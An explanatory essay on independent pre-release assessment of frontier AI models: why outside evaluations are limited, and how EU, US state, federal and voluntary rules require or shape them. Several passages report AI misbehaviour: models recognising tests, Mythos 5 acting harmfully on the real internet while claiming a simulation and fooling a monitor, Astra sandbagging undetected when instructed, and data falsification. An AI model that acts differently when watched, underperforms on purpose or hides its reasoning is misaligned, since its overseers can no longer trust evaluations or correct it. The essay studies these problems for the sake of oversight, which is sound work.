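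Outside assessors may also agree with a developer that a model is dangerous. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular also found a sharp rise in ability. On tests using real software with no planted weaknesses, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and found previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. But Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level.

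An outside assessor's agreement with a developer is stronger evidence when the assessor could easily have reached a different answer. Irregular's tests could have shown little improvement, so their result is real support for OpenAI's classification. METR's agreement about GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker support, because METR's own measurement had failed and it relied partly on OpenAI's scores. Some assessments also contain both good and bad news. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Apollo found much less data falsification by Astra than by Sol, but describes the outside testing as adding "texture rather than reassurance".

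### Assessments that nobody sees

All these cases are public and may not be typical. Under contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors had to submit their work for review and written approval before publishing it. OpenAI said it was checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contract treated any result from a model as confidential if the model was still unreleased when the assessor wanted to publish.

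If outsiders found that Heron was dangerous and its developer cancelled the release, a contract like this would give the outsiders no right to publish, because Heron would still be non-public. The public would then never hear about the cases where outside assessment worked best. A developer could also block an unfavourable report on a model it did release, which would make models look safer than they are. These two effects skew the published reports in different directions, and nobody can tell from the reports which effect is larger.

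Even a few missing reports could make serious findings look rarer than they are. Suppose outsiders complete 20 assessments and 5 find something serious. If developers block publication of 3 of those 5, readers see serious findings in 2 of 17 reports, or 12 per cent, when the true rate is 25 per cent.

METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential material, and that it did not change any conclusion or its tone because of OpenAI's review. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. Counting how many assessments developers commission, how many appear in system cards and how many are never published would help show how often developers use such rights.

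### From the test to real use

Readers of published results still have to infer what the model will do outside the test, and AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, shows how difficult that is. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built it to resemble a well-defended company network and did not deliberately plant a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

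Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the many caveats AISI published with the result in December 2026. The models' safeguards were off. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and one important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

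All of this made the test easier than an attack on a similar company would be. But AISI also said that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human to steer it could have improved the results, so a determined attacker might do better than the test suggests in other respects. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test establishes a fairly narrow point, that both Astra models can work out a long attack for themselves in conditions where Sol couldn't.

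Findings about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, are even harder to generalise from tests to real use than findings about capability. One success shows that a model can do a task, but good behaviour in a thousand tests shows only how the model behaves in similar situations. Such tests are still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond the task.

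### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, which METR had already raised about Opus 4, makes the gap between testing and use much worse. If Heron behaved safely only when it recognised a test, more tests of the same kind would not distinguish it from a model that always behaved safely.

Models' awareness of being tested is already a practical problem. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an AI agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

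A model can mistake a real setting for a simulation, as well as the reverse. Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation while it was acting on the real internet. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitors on the transcript, the monitor read the model's reasoning and accepted that no real harm was occurring.

Anthropic's attempt to measure improvement had the same difficulty. It rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. If they would have stopped in a real network, they might be much safer than the 30 per cent rate suggests. But they might also mistake a real network for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic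 is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

Reading a model's reasoning helps, but it may be becoming less useful. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform secretly, it could do so undetected. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra does this without being told to.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's clumsy misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved far less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought that a traditional test before release could never establish whether a model was hiding its misbehaviour or actually behaving better, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

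### A snapshot of a changing model

AISI described independent evaluations in 2024 as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and their results can be out of date before anyone sees them. For example, the version of Claude Opus 4 that alarmed Apollo never reached customers. OpenAI responded similarly about Zero Energy in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers got the model with stricter safeguards against risky requests. This is a fair objection to treating AISI's result as a measure of what an ordinary user can do, but a weaker objection to AISI's actual finding, which was about the model's underlying ability. That ability would matter if someone got round the safeguards or stole the weights.

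A model can also become more capable without being changed if it is given more computing power. AISI has found that agents' measured capability rises when testers let them use more of it. An assessor who stops a run after ten hours may therefore record a failure on a task that the model would complete for a customer with a larger budget. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have missed most of them.

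The tests also become outdated. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected this series of tests to last much longer, but the models passed the first time AISI tested them. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which model is more dangerous.

### Does a thin assessment do more harm than good?

If a model can change, recognise a test and act differently in use, it may be unsafe even when assessors find nothing, and there is a real danger that people will assume it is safe. A hospital that would have been wary of Heron might buy it because experts had examined it for a week. On this view, a weak assessment is worse than none, because it makes people less cautious when the risk is unchanged.

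Defenders reply that assessors can say exactly what they examined and how sure they are. Compare two statements about Heron:

- "Independent experts tested Heron and found no serious risk."
- "Two virologists spent five days with a near-final version. They found no sign that it helps novices, but could have missed abilities that take longer to draw out."

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was open about the limits of its assessment. It put a note about its lack of independence at the top, gave three incompatible estimates and explained why it trusted none of them. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on. AISI has likewise warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

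The reply works for people who read the assessor's own report, but most customers will see the result in a headline or in a launch announcement written by the developer. The omission Socket noticed in OpenAI's publicity for Astra shows how easily the less welcome part of an outside assessment can get left out. Careful wording therefore only partly answers the objection, and a very limited assessment that the developer is free to summarise could well leave the public worse informed.

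A stronger remedy is to state how large a danger the test would have caught. An assessor who reports "no incidents in nine runs" can add that a model that misbehaved a fifth of the time could still have passed, so that readers don't find the result more reassuring than it is.

### Limits that developers share

Developers face almost all of these problems in their own testing too. A model that recognises a test can distort OpenAI's results as easily as AISI's. Anthropic says that its auditing before release did not warn of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It also says that its staff had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. They have now added one, and they expect that other gaps remain. Developers also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a set of health tests because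 of a configuration error, and it revised some of its alignment tests within three weeks of the launch.

Developers have an advantage when the model keeps changing, because they can retest every version, while an outsider usually gets one or two. They can also look for causes in the training data, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, although it found no single root cause. They are in a worse position than outsiders on false assurance, because a developer that finds no danger in its own model gains directly if customers take that as proof of safety. It therefore has less reason than METR to put the doubts at the top of the page.

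## When is outside assessment required, and what must follow from it?

As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to let outsiders assess its models. California requires large developers to disclose how much they have used outside evaluators, and Illinois has passed the first American audit requirement, which starts in 2028. The European Union has gone further. Most leading Western developers have signed its code of practice, which provides for outside testing, and since August the European Commission has also been able to test models itself.

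A duty to disclose is much weaker than a duty to be audited. If Heron's developer has used no outside evaluators, it can satisfy a duty to disclose by publishing a sentence that says so, but it would be breaking the law if it had a duty to be audited.

The table compares who must undergo assessment, who carries it out, what it covers, what access the assessor gets, and what happens after a bad result.

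| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who is assessed | By whom | On what | With what access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 (applies to signatories) | Developers of models with systemic risk, with two exemptions | Qualified evaluators whom the developer appoints | Each systemic risk from the model | "Adequate", which can include the model's internals | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable |
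| EU AI Act, Article 92 (enforceable since August 2026) | Any provider of a general-purpose model | The Commission or experts it appoints | Compliance with the Act; systemic risks | The model and, on request, its source code | The Commission can demand fixes or a withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody has to be | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois' SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers with revenue above $500 million | A third party that the developer hires | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | Set by the Act | The developer publishes a summary; the state can seek penalties for violations |
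| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest developers | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | Whether its precautions are good enough | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions | The developer must respond; the government can suspend a model in an emergency |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether controls and monitoring work | Not specified | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

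### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks, which are risks of harm on a very large scale. The Act does not require developers to use outside assessors, but the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers only models with systemic risk, commits them to doing so. Developers sign the Code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance another way.

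Under Appendix 3.5 of that chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the conditions. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The developer must give them adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its word probabilities, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This would be far better than the black-box access most evaluators have had, but these are only examples of what "adequate" might mean.

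A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model it has good reason to consider safe. This exemption applies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on quick benchmark tests, and nothing known about its design or safeguards suggests greater risk. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a version of Heron that is better at French but no better at biology could be exempt from outside testing for biological weapons risk.

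Exempting minor updates from outside assessment makes sense when assessors are scarce. But the developer itself compares the new model with the safe reference model, and weak elicitation could hide an increase in danger. A model that was already on sale when the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as the safe reference, even if no outsider tested it.

The other exemption is for a signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory has to start looking early, for instance by publishing a call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory could abuse this exemption by offering such bad terms that every serious evaluator declines. But it must justify either exemption in the model report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises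 these models, so someone outside the company can at least object.

### The Commission's own tests

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the documents a developer has supplied don't show whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. It can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

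The developer doesn't choose the experts, which removes one of the main threats to independence, and it risks a fine if it refuses access. For providers of general-purpose models, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI, which tests models only when developers agree, has neither advantage.

The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They supplement routine assessment but can't replace it, because the Commission doesn't have to test any particular model, and it may act only after a model has been on sale for months. The powers probably matter most as a threat, because a developer that knows officials could send in their own experts has more reason to report accurately.

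### Should outside assessment be the default?

The European think tank interface argues that outside assessment should be the default, so developers would have to justify any exceptions. Some American groups want something similar. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. The institute's Nat Purser says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

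Requiring outside assessment by default would strengthen assessors' bargaining position, since a developer that needed an assessment to comply with the law couldn't simply walk away from the negotiation. It would also create steady demand. A firm that expects ten assessments a year can hire and train a biologist for them, which would be risky if the work depended on each developer's goodwill.

The usual objection to requiring outside assessment is that too few people can do it. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, says that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

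The severity of the shortage depends on what the rule requires. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If ten developers each released three substantially new models a year, outsiders would have to examine up to 120 combinations of model and risk. Under a rule like Illinois's, which requires one audit of each company per year, they would have to do only ten audits, though each would be a bigger job. A few dozen organisations could plausibly meet the demand for annual company audits sooner than the demand created by the Code.

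Lawmakers can also give the field time to grow. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois' 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build expertise. This seems better than the Code's exemption for developers that search for a qualified assessor and don't find one, because assessors can prepare for a known date, whereas the exemption lets developers go without outside assessment for as long as assessors are scarce. The drawback is that several generations of frontier models will come out before 2028.

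### American state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). A large developer's report on each new frontier model must also include the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but the developer may lawfully report that there were none.

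New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. MultiState reports that advocates pushed for mandatory audits in both states, but that neither final law requires them.

Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, imposes both a disclosure duty and an audit duty. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that before or when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report that includes the extent of any involvement by third-party evaluators. Large developers must also undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act's whistleblower protections start in January 2027, but the duty to have a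 framework starts in 2028, together with the audits.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for an audit at revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Illinois Act's framework requirements. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that auditors must assess whether internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company then publishes a summary and gives regulators a redacted version.

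A compliance audit has the same weakness as a management system certificate, since a developer can pass by following a lenient framework. The audit would still reveal if a company ignored its own rules, which the public currently has little chance of discovering.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of revenue, while the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. Illinois' penalties alone are therefore unlikely to deter a large developer, though an auditor's published finding that the developer broke its own safety rules might drive customers away.

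California has started preparing for audits but doesn't require them. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The Act states that no developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any developer.

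A developer might hire an auditor anyway because of a clause about lawsuits. If somebody sued over harm from Heron, a court could consider that Heron had been audited under the state's standards, although this wouldn't settle the case. That gives careful companies a reason to pay for an audit, but a careless one might seek the same protection from the cheapest auditor on the list. How well the system works will depend largely on how strictly the agency uses its power to suspend or terminate auditors.

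The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The two laws should help customers tell good auditors from bad ones, but they don't make an unwilling developer get an audit.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more ambitious. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It contains two forms of outside assessment, each for a different size of company.

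A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it complies with its own framework. The auditor would get timely access to all the staff, systems and records it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking.

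It could also pay the auditor, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result and neither had a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether the term would cover a tie like Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions, including those against harm from models that only employees use, are *good enough*. A verifier could therefore object to Heron's threshold of 50 per cent, whereas a compliance auditor could only check that the developer applied it.

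The bill treats precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This principle is reasonable but hard to apply. Two competent verifiers might disagree about whether Heron's value for vaccine research justified a small risk of an epidemic. Because the developer would choose among licensed verifiers, it could look for one that agreed with it.

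The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company couldn't stop a bad report from reaching the government. The rest of the timetable is tight:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about the recommendations.
- Within another 7 days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
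- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes the report with any permitted redactions.

If new evidence undermined a favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplementary report. This would partly solve the problem of assessments going out of date when someone discovers a new jailbreak.

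The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to report bad news. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This could also encourage defensive reports with so many warnings that readers can't tell which ones matter. The bill reduces the pressure from lawsuits by protecting licensed verifiers from most claims over catastrophic harm. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

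To allow for the shortage of assessors, the bill would delay the duty to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. Congress's auditors would also report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. But if the government were slow to issue the first licence, the duty on the largest developers could be delayed indefinitely.

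None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The sponsors may also disagree about state laws. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the original bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk audits and disclosure, a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed that version before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement.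 Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Outside audits have some support in both parties and among developers, and OpenAI backs the bill. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain with a Republican president.

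### Voluntary commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made the first broad international promise on outside assessment by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing the risks of their systems, so a company could keep both promises without allowing any outside assessment.

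The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. This gave outsiders commitments to hold developers to, but most frameworks leave external review to the developer's discretion. OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits it to having third parties test a model's capabilities or safeguards if it judges that the deployment warrants this and suitable testing is available. Anthropic's framework, which it rewrote in February 2026, is firmer in some circumstances. It provides for outside experts to read the company's risk reports with few or no redactions and comment on them publicly, but it doesn't let them veto a release.

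Other frameworks have covered less. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared several of them. One required regular third-party security audits for highly capable models, another mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard, and two didn't mention audits. Even the required audits covered only security, so an auditor could confirm that nobody could steal Heron's weights without checking whether Heron helps novices.

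Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promises four layers of control: it will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it too, and have a board committee receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and models that hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways.

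The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because its signatories promise to use an outside assessor rather than just explain whether they do. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The four promises include no deadline or penalty, and a company could probably satisfy the third by hiring a sympathetic consultant for two weeks.

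The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In December, AP still described the accord as voluntary. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline would fall around the start of February 2027.

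An earlier executive order, dated 2 June 2026, concerns government testing. MeriTalk reports that it told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to require licences or advance approval.

### What a bad finding can change

Two weeks before Heron's launch, an outside team finds that a patient novice can bypass the safeguards and get real help with a weapon. Under nearly all of these rules, the developer still decides what to do next.

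The EU is the exception. If a Commission evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict Heron's availability, withdraw Heron from the market or recall it, and could fine a developer that refused. The outside team would have no such power, even if the developer had appointed it under Appendix 3.5. Signatories to the Code promise to go ahead only if they consider the systemic risks acceptable, so the developer would make that judgement, using the team's finding as evidence. The AI Office could later challenge the judgement.

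In Illinois, an auditor who found that the developer had broken its own release policy could not stop the launch either. The finding would appear in a summary, perhaps months later, and might help the attorney general prove a violation. Under the White House Accord, the board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but none of the four promises requires the company to keep Heron off the market until then.

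Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. Penalties could reach $10 million a day for each violation.

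The threshold for using this power is high, since "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. For less urgent faults, the developer would have to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, but the bill lists no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring some corrections.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would instead have the government examine each covered model before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, would have 30 days to review a model, with the option of another 30. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. This is the closest of these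 proposals to a release gate, but the reviewer would be an intelligence agency that may want to keep some of a model's hacking abilities for its own use.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She is right that a developer can ignore a report, but publishing it is one of those tools. A hospital that read about Heron's weakness might cancel its order, and an insurer might refuse to cover the company.

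Many of these rules don't guarantee publication. Under the accord's four promises, the outside auditor's report goes to a board committee, with no mention of the public. California's law requires the developer to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and disclose the extent of outsiders' involvement. An outside finding that formed part of such an assessment should therefore appear in some form, but one from a separate contract might not. The developer writes the summary in either case.

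Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives fuller information than the public does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports when needed to reduce risks, but not for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". A summary could omit the outside team's reasoning about Heron.

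The FRONTIER Act would set the most demanding rules on redaction. Developers could redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but would have to describe and justify each type of redaction. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction to a verifier's report went too far, the Under Secretary would review it within 30 days and could read the unredacted report.
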